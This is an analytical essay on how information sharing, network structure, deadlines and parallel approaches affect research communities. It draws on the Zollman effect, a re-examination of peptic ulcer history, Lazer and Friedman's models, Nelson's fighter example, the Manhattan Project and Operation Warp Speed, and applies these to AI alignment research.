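Models like these show that something could happen. Šešelja argues that when a highly simplified model is first proposed, it typically gives an explanation, but nobody can yet specify the conditions under which that explanation applies. We learn that heavy sharing might lead a community astray, but not whether any actual community is at risk. She and Frey had made a stronger claim in *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* (2018), that it is unwarranted to treat the results of such simulations as information about actual science. According to Šešelja, Conor Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021) reply that someone who only wants to show that a thing is possible need not validate the model against data, and that plausibility arguments and a stylised historical case may be enough.

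Peptic ulcer research has almost always been the historical example of sharing results doing harm. A 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer found no bacteria. Zollman wrote in 2010 that the study "was too influential", and that its wide acceptance ended the variety of research that had existed a few years before. Many other philosophers have repeated the story.

Palmer found no spiral bacteria because his stain could not show them. Freedberg and Barron had warned about that stain in 1940 and recommended a silver one, in a paper that Palmer cited. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, ask why nobody objected if everyone was reading Palmer. They suspect that hardly anyone was still working on bacteria by 1954.

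To find out, they searched the medical database PubMed for English-language papers published between 1943 and 1953 on the causes of ulcers. They obtained 163 of the 184 papers and discarded one that the database had mislabelled. Of the remaining 162, four mention bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discusses the idea in any detail. The string "acid" appears in 145.

A broader PubMed search finds 10 papers from 1943 to 1953 that mention both peptic ulcers and bacteria, and 13 from 1954 to 1964, after Palmer. That is about 0.4% of all PubMed's ulcer papers in each period. If Palmer had ended an active line of research, we would expect the share to fall. Most of the 10 earlier papers weren't about bacteria as a cause of ulcers.

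Radomski and colleagues describe several other reasons why doctors may have lost interest in bacteria as a cause of ulcers. The early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes. Edward Rosenow, the best known of them, thought streptococci from the teeth and tonsils caused ulcers, but others could not reproduce his results. From 1943 surgeons could treat ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, and this seemed to work. Many doctors also blamed stress, especially when ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War. By 1950 some researchers were proposing that several causes acted together, including acid but not bacteria. This history differs greatly from one in which a community chose between two hypotheses and was misled by one study.

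The evidence has limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. It covers one database and one language, and software rather than people had labelled 80 of the 186 entries the search returned, so some papers on bacteria may be missing. Citation records for the period were too sparse to show how many people relied on Palmer. Because the search begins in 1943, it can't explain why the bacterial hypothesis was already so unpopular. Perhaps the failed work on the wrong microbes put people off looking for the right one, in which case something like Zollman's story may have happened a generation earlier, but testing that would require evidence from earlier decades. The search does undermine the claim that Palmer's paper turned researchers away from the bacterial hypothesis.

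Radomski and colleagues doubt that philosophers will easily find a replacement. A suitable case needs a field that pursued the better hypothesis and then dropped it, mainly because a misleading result spread widely. Mendelian genetics and continental drift are the other famous cases of a good idea neglected, but a widely spread misleading result doesn't seem to be the main cause in either. A discouraging result more often starts a controversy, which keeps both hypotheses alive. Wide circulation also gives more people the chance to spot a flaw in a study.

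The shortage of examples is weaker evidence than it looks, because history records only the mistakes that somebody later corrected. If a field wrongly dropped a good idea fifty years ago and nobody has gone back to it, no historian can list the case. Still, a defender of the Zollman effect now has models and some experiments to point to, but no clear historical example. (Šešelja is an author of the ulcer study and of both papers with Frey, so these criticisms are less independent than the number of titles suggests.)

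### A tradeoff that depends on the question

In his 2025 survey, Zollman makes a broader and safer claim than the original finding. In both bandit and landscape models, a community facing a hard problem does better when its members try different things, whatever produces the variety, though usually with the delay described earlier. On easy problems variety helps little, because individuals are likely to find the answer on their own. Rosenstock and colleagues agree on the central point, since they found a need for transient diversity in every model they examined. In several laboratory experiments that Zollman reviews, groups searching for good solutions sometimes did better when members saw less of each other's work, because they tried more different things.

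A field therefore can't tell how much accuracy it loses by agreeing quickly unless it knows how hard its question is. Researchers can share everything and lose nothing if the question is easy, but they may have to choose between an early answer and a more reliable one if it is hard. In an early draft, Rosenstock and colleagues wrote that communities usually can't know which situation they are in, and concluded that reducing communication was bad advice across the board. In the published paper, they recommend only that people worry less about the effect and look for it where inquiry is difficult.

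In the simulations, communities took longer to agree in the settings that showed a larger effect, so a long disagreement in a field that shares its results freely suggests a hard question. Quick agreement is harder to interpret. A complete network agrees quickly when the better option is obvious, but it can also do so when a few bad rounds have put everybody off a good option. In either case, its members would see colleagues who agree with them and no reason to run another test.

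Alignment researchers probably face one of the harder questions. They disagree about whether today's methods will generalise, so they may learn little from even a clean experiment about which approach is better. Each result should then shift their opinions only slightly, as in Zollman's model, though a wrong choice would do far more harm than it does there.

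## How does a deadline change which community does best?

Nearly all the comparisons so far let each community run until it finished, and measured accuracy and speed separately. A field with a deadline needs a measure that combines the two, such as the probability that it has the right answer by that date.

Lazer and Friedman's *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* (Harvard working paper 2005, journal version 2007) compared communities throughout a search. In their simulations, well-connected communities did better at first but poorly connected ones later overtook them, so the well-connected communities did best if the deadline came early enough.

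### Rugged problems

Lazer and Friedman gave their agents rugged problems, which have many solutions that are better than anything similar to them but not the best overall. Suppose, for example, that a solution consists of two yes-or-no choices. No to both is worth 0.6, yes to only the first 0.4, yes to only the second 0.5, and yes to both 0.9. Someone who starts with no to both and tries changing one choice at a time will stay at 0.6, because either change makes things worse, and will never find the solution worth 0.9.

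In the main simulations, a solution has 20 such choices (N = 20), so there are 2^20, or about a million, possible solutions. Each choice adds to the solution's value by an amount that depends on the choice itself and on five others (K = 5). Changing one choice therefore alters about six of the twenty contributions, raising some and lowering others. If K were 0, an agent could improve each choice separately and would always reach the best solution.

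A hundred agents begin with random solutions. At each step, an agent looks at the solutions of the agents it is linked to. If the best of these beats its own, the agent copies it. Otherwise, the agent changes one of the twenty choices in its own solution at random and keeps the change if it helps. Lazer and Friedman averaged the results over 1,000 different problem spaces.

The complete network took an early lead. We can see why by assuming that everybody copies perfectly at every step. In the first step, all hundred agents adopt the best of their starting solutions, and the other 99 disappear. In the next step, they all tinker with that solution. It has only twenty choices to change, so the agents try each change about five times over, and the chance that they miss any particular one is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. They all adopt the best change, tinker again, and soon reach a solution that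 no single change can improve. The community improves quickly, but it explores only the improvements to one starting solution.

In a line, each agent is linked only to the people beside her, so a good solution spreads at most one place per step in each direction. After 16 steps it can have reached at most 33 people, including the person who started with it. A line of a hundred must therefore still hold solutions that descend from at least four different starting points. Lazer and Friedman found that the line's average performance caught up with the complete network's at about step 16, when the line still held about 13 different solutions. The line kept improving after that and ended higher.

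The best network therefore depends on when performance is measured. Lazer and Friedman also tried networks between these extremes by adding different numbers of shortcuts, which are links between agents who would otherwise be far apart. The number that gave the best performance fell each time the horizon lengthened, from step 10 to steps 15, 25 and 55, so a community with a shorter deadline does best with more shortcuts.

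On simple problems, the connected network reached the same answer as the others but sooner, so it was at least as good a choice at any deadline. This agrees with what Rosenstock and colleagues found for easy bandit problems.

### What the agents copy

Lazer and Friedman's agents always copy the best solution they can see. People may not, and experiments with people have given mixed results. Mason and Watts ran a search task on eight different networks and concluded, in a sentence that Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, quote, that "efficient networks perform unambiguously better than inefficient networks". An efficient network here is one that spreads information quickly. (Zollman's 2025 survey lists this experiment among those where limiting information sometimes helped, which is hard to square with that sentence.)

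Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, offer an explanation. They simulated 100 agents for 200 steps on rugged problems with N = 15 and K = 7. Each agent looked at three of her contacts and considered either the best of their solutions or the most common one, depending on the run. She adopted that solution only if it beat her own, and otherwise tinkered with her own.

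Sparse networks did better when agents copied their best-performing contact, as Lazer and Friedman had found, but well-connected networks did better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts. Copying the most common solution spreads new solutions slowly, so the community keeps exploring even when it is well connected, and the extra links help good solutions spread. Mason and Watts's participants seem to have behaved a bit like this, as they were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three members of their group already had.

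In every network that Barkoczi and Galesic tried, following the crowd also gave better results in the end than copying the best contact. But groups that copied the best contact were ahead in the short run, and fell behind only after their members had all settled on one inferior solution. So copying the best contact is the better strategy only if the deadline is early.

The agents in these models share only finished solutions, but Akçakır and colleagues let agents share expertise too. Each of their 16 agents has one of 100 skills, which lets her see some solutions that other agents in her position would miss. An agent who collaborates asks her neighbours what they would try in her place. The line beat the complete network when agents only copied, but the complete network won when they only collaborated, because its extra links gave each agent more skills to draw on.

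Collaboration raised the value of the best solution anybody found, but it had a drawback that matters under a deadline. In groups that never copied, the average member ended up far behind the best one, because nobody adopted the best member's discovery. A small amount of copying closed most of this gap in the long run, though the whole group could take longer to benefit. Whether this is a problem depends on who needs the answer. A drug company needs only one of its teams to find a working drug. Alignment research may be less like this, because one laboratory's right answer does not make another laboratory's system safe until that laboratory uses it.

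The best evidence from human subjects that groups can do better by sharing solutions more slowly is probably the 16 data science competitions described in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*. Participants worked on difficult statistical modelling problems in networks that differed in how efficiently they passed on solutions. In every trial, the groups with inefficient networks had found the better solution by the end of the competition, and their average solutions were also better. These competitions had an end date, so a deadline doesn't automatically favour the faster group. It has to come before the slower group has had time to catch up.

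### A fixed deadline

How late that is depends on how much slower and more accurate the slow community is. The numbers in this example are invented but lie within the range Zollman found for communities of six. A fast community reaches the right consensus with probability 0.82 and takes 200 rounds on average. A slow community reaches it with probability 0.89 and takes 1,000 rounds on average. Each community is wrong the rest of the time.

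We also need to know how much the finishing times vary. Assume that they follow an exponential distribution, which means that a community still undecided has the same chance of finishing in the next round however long it has been working. Assume too that right and wrong answers take equally long. If a community's average time is m, the probability that it has finished by round T is 1 − e^(−T/m), so:

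- Fast community right by round T: 0.82 × (1 − e^(−T/200))
- Slow community right by round T: 0.89 × (1 − e^(−T/1,000))

| Deadline (rounds) | Fast community right in time | Slow community right in time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 2,000 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 2,540 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 5,000 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

By the time the slow community catches up, the fast one has almost certainly finished, so the slow community does better once 0.89 × (1 − e^(−T/1,000)) exceeds 0.82. This requires e^(−T/1,000) to be less than 0.07 ÷ 0.89, or about 0.079, so T must be greater than about 2,540.

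A deadline equal to the slow community's average finishing time, 1,000 rounds, is far too short for it to do best. It has a 37% chance of not finishing by then, which greatly outweighs its seven-point advantage in accuracy. The deadline has to be about two and a half times that average before the slow community does better than the fast one.

This multiple comes partly from the exponential assumption, which makes finishing times vary a lot. If each community always took exactly its average time, the slow one would do better at any deadline of 1,000 rounds or more. Real finishing times probably vary less than exponential ones, since a slow community is unlikely to collect enough evidence in its first few rounds. The true threshold for communities like these may therefore be between 1,000 and 2,540 rounds. The threshold would be later if wrong answers come sooner than right ones, because right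 answers would then take longer than the overall average.

### A deadline nobody knows

Alignment researchers don't have a fixed deadline, because timelines are uncertain. The simplest way to add this to the example is to draw the deadline from an exponential distribution with a mean of M rounds. If the deadline hasn't arrived yet, the chance that it arrives in the next round is then always the same.

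Finishing and the deadline are now in a race. When two events both have exponential times, the chance that one comes first is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates. A community that finishes on average once in m rounds therefore beats the deadline with probability (1/m) ÷ (1/m + 1/M), which simplifies to M ÷ (M + m). The slow community is the better choice if:

0.89 × M ÷ (M + 1,000) > 0.82 × M ÷ (M + 200)

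Multiplying out gives 0.89M + 178 > 0.82M + 820, or 0.07M > 642, so the mean deadline must be more than about 9,170 rounds away, over three and a half times the threshold for a fixed deadline.

The threshold rises because an early deadline hurts the slow community much more than a late one helps it. The slow community is 40 percentage points behind at 500 rounds but only seven points ahead with unlimited time. Suppose the field knows that the deadline will be either 500 or 5,000 rounds away. The slow community does 40 points worse with the early deadline and about six points better with the late one, so we should choose it only if the late deadline is more than six times as likely.

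For the same reason, it's a mistake to plan for the average date in a forecast. If the deadline is certain to come at round 3,000, the slow community reaches the right answer in time with probability 0.85 and the fast one with probability 0.82. If 3,000 is only the mean of an exponential distribution, those probabilities drop to 0.67 and 0.77. Two researchers could agree on the average date and on everything about the two communities, and still prefer different communities because one researcher is less certain about the date.

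The figure of 9,170 is only a rough guide, because it assumes an exponential distribution, which puts a lot of weight on early dates. The deadline has a 63% chance of arriving before its mean. Someone confident that the deadline won't arrive in the first thousand rounds would get a lower threshold, closer to the one for a fixed deadline. Someone who gives a substantial probability to a deadline in the next few hundred rounds, as people with short timelines in effect do, might never prefer the slow community, however long the tail of their forecast is.

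### Patience and free-riding

Economists usually handle this kind of uncertainty by discounting the future. If the deadline has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a benefit one round away is worth 90% as much as a benefit now, and a benefit two rounds away is worth 81% as much. A community that expects an early deadline therefore makes the same calculations as an impatient one.

*Learning faster or more precisely?* (Wuggenig 2014) studies networks of agents who discount the future in this way. Unlike Zollman's agents, they think ahead. They know that trying an uncertain option now may teach them something useful later, and that their neighbours may try it for them. The safe option always yields 0. The risky option is either bad, and never succeeds, or good, and has a probability π of producing a breakthrough in each full trial. A single breakthrough proves that the option is good. The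 agents can experiment for two rounds, after which they can only pass on reports of what has happened.

Agents who think ahead are tempted to free-ride by letting others run the trials and learning from the results. In a complete network they see those results immediately, so waiting is attractive. In a ring (Zollman's cycle) or a star, where the only links are between one central agent and each of the others, some results arrive late. Wuggenig shows that agents often respond by running more experiments of their own.

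Wuggenig gives an example with 12 agents, a discount factor of 0.9 and π = 0.2, where the risky option is worth 1 on average if it is good and −1 if it is bad. An agent who did not think ahead would stop experimenting once their probability that the option is good fell below 0.5, but the agents in the example keep doing at least some experiments until it falls to about 0.26. The outer members of a star put all their effort into the risky option once their probability reaches about 0.42, whereas members of a complete network do so only at about 0.46.

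Extra trials make the community more accurate because they reduce the chance of dropping a good option. With π = 0.2, the chance that a good option fails every trial is about 26% for six trials (0.8^6) and about 7% for twelve (0.8^12).

Whether this accuracy makes up for the delay depends on the discount factor. Wuggenig looks at cases where the outer members of the star are willing to experiment for a second round while agents in the other networks stop after one. If links cost nothing, the star is best for very patient agents and the complete network is best for very impatient ones. The invented example shows the same pattern, although Wuggenig's agents reason quite differently from those in Zollman's model.

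Her results support sparse networks only weakly. The star does well at low probabilities partly because its central member does no experiments and benefits from everyone else's results. She points out that a complete network in which only some members experimented might do just as well. The case for sparse networks is also weaker in larger communities. She computed the best network for a grid of values of π and the discount factor, starting from a probability of 0.45 and with free links. The complete network was best in 37% of cases with five agents and in 61% with 25, while the star's share fell from 18% to 1%. In most of the other cases the networks tied. A large community with good communication already has enough people experimenting.

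### Being wrong or being undecided

So far the example has counted only right answers, as if it made no difference whether a community that failed had the wrong answer or no answer. For a slow community this matters a lot, because most of its failures before an early deadline are of the second kind. At a deadline of 1,000 rounds, the two communities have these probabilities:

| | Right consensus | Wrong consensus | No consensus |
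|---|---|---|---|
| Fast community | 0.814 | 0.179 | 0.007 |
| Slow community | 0.563 | 0.070 | 0.368 |

Suppose a right consensus is worth 1, no consensus 0, and a wrong consensus −c. The fast community is worth 0.814 − 0.179c on average, and the slow one 0.563 − 0.070c, so the slow community is better if c is more than about 2.3. A field that thinks a wrong consensus is three times as bad as a right one is good should choose the slow community, even though the slow community is much less likely to have the right answer in time.

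Now suppose that having no consensus also carries a loss of 1. The fast community hardly ever ends up undecided, so its value falls only to 0.807 − 0.179c. The slow community's value falls to 0.195 − 0.070c. The slow community is now better only if c is more than 0.612 ÷ 0.109, or about 5.6.

Finally, suppose that no consensus is just as bad as a wrong one. Then only the chance of being right in time matters, and it is 0.81 for the fast community and 0.56 for the slow one. The fast community does better however large c is.

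These cases all follow one rule. Choosing the slow community reduces the chance of a wrong consensus by 0.109 and raises the chance of no consensus by 0.361. If c is the harm from a wrong consensus and n is the harm from no consensus, the slow community is better when c is greater than about 2.3 + 3.3n. So if no consensus does more than about 30% as much harm as a wrong one, the slow community is never better at this deadline.

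A later deadline makes the slow community easier to justify, because fewer of its runs are still undecided:

| Deadline (rounds) | Slow community is better if c exceeds (no consensus costs 0) | Slow community is better if c exceeds (no consensus costs 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| 2,000 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

The slow community needs at least 2,540 rounds to be the better choice if we count only right answers, but it can be better with 500 if a wrong consensus does real harm and indecision does little.

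### What developers do when researchers disagree

In alignment research, the harm from having no consensus depends largely on what AI developers do when a system is ready but researchers still disagree about how to align it. Developers might hold the system back, as some recently have over safety doubts, or release it anyway, using whichever alignment method they prefer.

If developers hold a system back while scientists disagree about its safety, the main harm from disagreement is delay. People wait longer for the system's benefits, and the developer may lose ground to competitors. A wrong consensus could be far worse, because developers would release a dangerous system while confident that it was safe. If the harm from a wrong consensus is, say, 20 times the benefit of a right one, and the harm from no consensus is about equal to that benefit, the slow community does much better.

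If developers release the system anyway, disagreement gives hardly any protection, and the outcome depends on the probability q that the method they choose works. At a deadline of 1,000 rounds, the fast community leads to a working method with probability 0.814 + 0.007q, and the slow one with probability 0.563 + 0.368q. The slow community is better only if q is more than about 0.70. A q that high might be realistic if the field has narrowed the choice to two approaches and the evidence clearly favors one. It seems much less likely if researchers are still divided among a dozen approaches.

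Nobody can be sure whether developers would hold a system back or release it without a consensus. Suppose that a wrong consensus causes a loss of 10, that holding a system back causes none, and that releasing it without a consensus causes the same loss as a wrong consensus. If developers hold back with probability h, the average loss from having no consensus is 10 × (1 − h). By the rule above, the slow community is better only if 10 is more than 2.3 + 33 × (1 − h), which requires h to be more than about 0.77. This threshold doesn't change much if both losses are larger. If they are 100, h must still be more than about 0.70.

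Releasing a system without a consensus may be less dangerous than this assumes. Developers who know that experts disagree may watch the system more closely, limit who can use it, or keep a second method in reserve. They would see less need for these precautions after a wrong consensus. But a developer who wants to release a system can always find some experts who support its method, and a divided field will struggle to object with much authority.

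Other fields differ in what happens while experts disagree. A drug company usually can't sell a new drug until a regulator accepts the evidence that it works, so disagreement tends to keep the drug off the market. People continue to burn fossil fuels until governments act, so disagreement about climate change lets the harm go on. Researchers who value slow and careful exploration should therefore care a great deal about whether AI is treated more like a new drug or more like fossil fuels.

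If developers would wait as long as necessary, there would be no deadline, only a loss from waiting. In the example, the slow community would need on average about 370 rounds beyond round 1,000, and the fast one about one round. The slow community would be right seven percentage points more often and wrong seven points less often, a gain of 0.07 + 0.07c. With c = 10 the gain is 0.77, so the extra wait would be worthwhile if the loss from it were less than about three quarters of the value of a right answer.

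If several companies can build a dangerous system, the deadline comes when the first of them releases one. A company that holds back its own system therefore gives the field more time only if the others also wait or are too far behind to have dangerous systems yet.

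## Does exploring many approaches have to be slow?

In the network models, communities that try many options also take a long time to agree. Each researcher tries whichever option looks best to them, so a community tries different options only while its members disagree about which is best.

A real community can also get variety by assigning people to options. Suppose that Zollman's six researchers share everything, but three of them agree to keep trying the new treatment, whatever they come to think of it, until the evidence is overwhelming either way. These three can supply the roughly 1,150 batches that an undecided researcher needs to become 99.99% sure in about 380 rounds, which is about the shortest time a cycle of six can take. A group that waits for this much evidence will choose wrongly about once in 10,000 times, whereas Zollman's sparsest networks went wrong about once in ten.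 If the new treatment is worse, the group finds that out just as quickly. But some researchers may spend a long time on a treatment they think is inferior.

A field can therefore try more options without taking longer to agree, if it has enough people and some way of getting them to spread out across those options.

### What five approaches are worth

Suppose five groups each pursue a different approach to a problem, and each approach has a 10% chance of working. If the chances are independent, all five fail with probability 0.9^5, or about 0.59, so at least one succeeds with probability of about 0.41. The five groups take no longer than one group would, and they are about four times as likely to find an answer.

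Approaches are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the chances that the others will work. Approaches within one field often aren't independent because they rest on the same assumptions. When a shared assumption turns out to be false, several approaches fail at once, which is called correlated failure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one false assumption makes all five approaches fail, and that each has a 20% chance of working otherwise. Each approach still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^5), or about 34%.

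| Number of approaches | At least one works, if independent | At least one works, if all share the doubtful assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.49 |

Adding approaches that share the assumption can't raise the last column above 0.5. If a field already has ten such approaches, an eleventh adds only about one percentage point, while one that has the same 10% chance but doesn't share the assumption adds between five and six. Researchers who want to know how well protected their field is should therefore count its assumptions as well as its approaches.

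These figures also assume that a new group takes nothing away from the existing ones. If the number of researchers is fixed, each new approach leaves fewer people for the rest, and an approach may need some minimum effort before it has any real chance. Suppose a single concentrated effort would succeed with probability 25%, but dividing the same people among five approaches cuts each one's chance to 2%. The chance that at least one of the five succeeds is then 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%, so the field would do much better to concentrate.

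The five smaller efforts would match the concentrated one if each had a 5.6% chance of success, so an approach with a fifth of the people would need to keep a little more than a fifth of its chance. This is quite likely if the concentrated effort is already well staffed, because extra people on one project usually help less and less. It's unlikely if a fifth of the people can't run the necessary experiments.

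### Nelson's fighter plane

Economists studied this choice in the 1950s, when the US Air Force was paying for weapons that nobody yet knew how to build. Richard Nelson, who worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, published an influential analysis in 1961. Scherer (2011) retells its main example in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*.

The Air Force wants a new fighter and has several possible designs. Building and testing each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each test has a 40% chance of showing that the design is good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor, and finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and then finish only one, choosing a good design if the tests have found any.

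With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100, or $90 million. With two, the chance that both are poor is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100, or $88 million, which is $2 million less. The table extends the calculation and adds the chance of finishing within 45 months, which requires a good design in the first set of prototypes.

| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Chance of finishing within 45 months |
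|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 0.40 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 0.64 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 0.78 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 0.87 |
| Five at once | 103.9 | 42.3 | 0.92 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 0.40 |

Nelson assumed that each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, which makes three prototypes the best choice. Scherer points out that Nelson left out the plan in the last row, where the Air Force builds a second prototype only if the first disappoints, and a third only if the second does. This plan is the cheapest before counting the cost of delay, and it beats every parallel plan in the table if a month's delay costs less than about $0.5 million. But under a 45-month deadline it is no better than building a single prototype, because a good design found at the second attempt would not be ready until month 60.

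Parallel work is worthwhile in this example because prototypes are cheap compared with finishing the aircraft. The Air Force spends $10 million per design to learn about several, then drops all but one before the large expenses begin. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson 1959) recommends this strategy when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which alternative is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. Cheap prototypes matter less if the uncertainty is in the later stages, because a field would then have to carry several approaches through the expensive stages too.

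The benefit of each additional path shrinks quickly. The second prototype saves about seven months on average, the third about four, the fourth under three and the fifth under two. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, reports that RAND researchers found the gains fall off at three or four parallel paths. The best number is larger if each path is unlikely to succeed. Scherer calculated how many trials a firm should run if each has a 1% chance of success, as when drug companies look for promising molecules. For one set of costs and benefits, the most profitable single-round plan was 108 simultaneous trials.

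### The Manhattan Project

Nelson illustrated parallel development with the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium and is extremely hard to separate from the rest, or plutonium, which has to be made in a nuclear reactor. In May 1942 the programme's leaders were studying five methods of producing these materials. One of them, James Conant, wrote that all five methods looked equally promising but that unforeseen delays might make some six months or a year slower than others. In a letter that Lenfle quotes, he warned that dropping any of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

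Exploring approaches in parallel can make a field faster as well as more likely to succeed. Suppose a programme has five methods, and unforeseen problems will delay each one independently by anything from nothing to 12 months, with every length equally likely. A method chosen at random will be six months late on average. If the programme runs all five and uses whichever finishes first, the average delay is 12 ÷ 6, or two months.

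In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) reports that the US programme spent $1.83 billion up to August 1945, or roughly $30 billion in 2016 dollars. The table gives his estimates of each route's share.

| Route to bomb material | Share of cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion (uranium) | 26% | Late; became the middle stage of a combined process in 1945 |
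| Electromagnetic separation (uranium) | 24% | Late; became the final stage |
| Thermal diffusion (uranium) | 1% | Rejected at first; added in 1944 as the first stage |
| Plutonium reactors at Hanford | 20% | Worked, but the material did not suit the planned bomb |
| Centrifuges (uranium) | small | Cancelled as a production method in November 1942 |

By the spring of 1944 the project had problems with both uranium and plutonium. None of the uranium plants was enriching its product enough. The planned bomb design, called the gun, fired one piece of material into another. In April the first reactor-made plutonium reached the Los Alamos laboratory, where physicists found that its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples. A plutonium gun would therefore go off too early and fizzle, and by July the project's leaders had accepted that it would never work. They could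 still use the gun design with uranium, but they didn't have enough, and they had no design for a plutonium bomb.

Two backup approaches got the project out of this trouble. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, had kept a small group working from the start on implosion, which uses explosives to crush a ball of plutonium. When the crisis came, he reorganised the whole laboratory around implosion within two weeks. His staff settled the design in about February 1945 and tested it successfully on 16 July. On the uranium side, Oppenheimer suggested in June 1944 that thermal diffusion, which could never enrich uranium far enough by itself, might supply slightly enriched material to the other plants. Engineers then linked three rival methods into one chain, and Lenfle thinks this very probably saved the uranium bomb.

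The benefit of the plutonium programme as a whole is harder to judge. Ord notes that the US finished its first uranium bomb and its first plutonium bomb within three days of each other, so the uranium route alone would have met the same date. In hindsight, plutonium was a backup that the first bomb didn't need, though nobody could have known this in the summer of 1944. Plutonium also went on to supply more bombs at about a third of the cost. The value of the implosion group is clearer, because without it the project would have spent a fifth of its budget, some $370 million, on plutonium that it couldn't use.

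Los Alamos also shows that people can pursue different approaches while sharing what they learn. Its scientists held a weekly colloquium for all staff and tried to spread information through the laboratory as efficiently as they could. The implosion group survived there because Oppenheimer had assigned people to it, even though some colleagues doubted that implosion was possible.

Running several paths did not protect the programme from every mistake. Small teams got centrifuges working after the war, and these were about 50 times as efficient as the other separation methods. Ord thinks engineers could have done this during the war if they had not committed so early to one basic design. German scientists made a worse mistake. They mismeasured how well graphite would work in a reactor, rejected it, and never found the error, which left them dependent on scarce heavy water. This resembles the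 wrong consensus in the network models, since one bad result ended the tests that could have corrected it. But more communication would have helped here, since British scientists had made the same mistake and learned of it from the Americans.

### Operation Warp Speed

On 15 May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, with a target of 300 million doses, the first by January 2021. According to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, officials backed different technologies so that a problem with one would not stop the others. They considered four technologies and supported six vaccines based on three of them. Two of the three had never produced a licensed vaccine. Spending commitments reached about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021, including manufacturing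 and the purchase of doses.

The table gives the position on 27 March 2021, from GAO's *COVID-19* (2021).

| Technology | Vaccine | Position in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger RNA (new) | Pfizer/BioNTech | Authorised 11 December 2020 |
| Messenger RNA (new) | Moderna | Authorised 18 December 2020 |
| Harmless virus as carrier (new) | Janssen | Authorised 27 February 2021 |
| Harmless virus as carrier (new) | AstraZeneca | In large trials, not authorised |
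| Purified protein (proven) | Novavax | In large trials, not authorised |
| Purified protein (proven) | Sanofi/GSK | Only starting its mid-sized trial |

Purified proteins, the vaccine technology with the best record, were also the slowest. A cautious planner who had backed only them would still have had no authorised vaccine more than three months after the first messenger RNA vaccine went into use. A planner who had guessed right and backed only Pfizer would have lost almost no time but would have had far fewer doses, because factories were short of capacity, materials and trained staff. By the end of January 2021, the two companies with authorised vaccines had together released about 64 million doses, roughly a third of what the government had ordered from them for the end of March.

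Having spare vaccines also helped in April 2021, when US health agencies recommended pausing Janssen's vaccine after six people developed a rare and severe kind of blood clot. Doctors could keep using the other two.

These technologies were less independent than they look, because all six vaccines train the immune system to recognise the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter human cells. Using three technologies protected the programme against failures in manufacturing, safety or delivery, but if the spike had been the wrong target, all six vaccines would probably have failed. The spike turned out to be a good target, and the first two vaccines were about 95% effective in trials.

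### What both projects had

Both projects could fund extra approaches without underfunding the main one. Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, thought that if one method was good and another promising, the project should build both, because time mattered more than money. Few research fields have a budget like this, and even a large budget can't always buy enough skilled people. Ord estimates that scientific work accounted for only 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost, yet scientists were its scarcest resource, since no country could train or attract many more elite physicists in six years. Oppenheimer could save the plutonium bomb largely because the gun design was nearly finished and he could move its staff to implosion.

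Both also had someone with the authority to add, combine or drop paths. Lenfle considers strong central management indispensable to the strategy. A scientific field usually has no such manager, though funders can play part of the role.

The most important advantage may have been a clear test of success. The July 1945 explosion showed at once that implosion worked, and trials with thousands of volunteers showed whether vaccinated people fell ill less often. The earlier arithmetic implicitly depends on a test like this, because it gives the chance that at least one approach works, and a working approach is of little use if nobody can tell which one it is.

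Suppose that the five independent approaches each have a 10% chance of working, but the test is imperfect. It passes 90% of approaches that work and also 20% of those that don't. Each approach then has a 0.09 chance of working and passing, and a 0.18 chance of passing without working, so only a third of those that pass really work. If the field adopts one of the approaches that pass, chosen at random, the outcomes are:

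| | Adopts an approach that works | Adopts one that doesn't | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approach, poor test | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Five approaches, poor test | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Five approaches, better test (passes 2% of those that don't work) | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

With the poor test, trying five approaches nearly triples the chance of a right answer, but it also nearly triples the chance of a wrong consensus, from 0.18 to 0.53, because the test has more chances to pass a wrong answer. The better test cuts the chance of a wrong consensus to 0.07 and raises the chance of a right one. Alignment researchers disagree about whether good behaviour in today's tests will last, so their tests are probably closer to the poor test than to a vaccine trial. Improving those tests may help them more than trying another approach.

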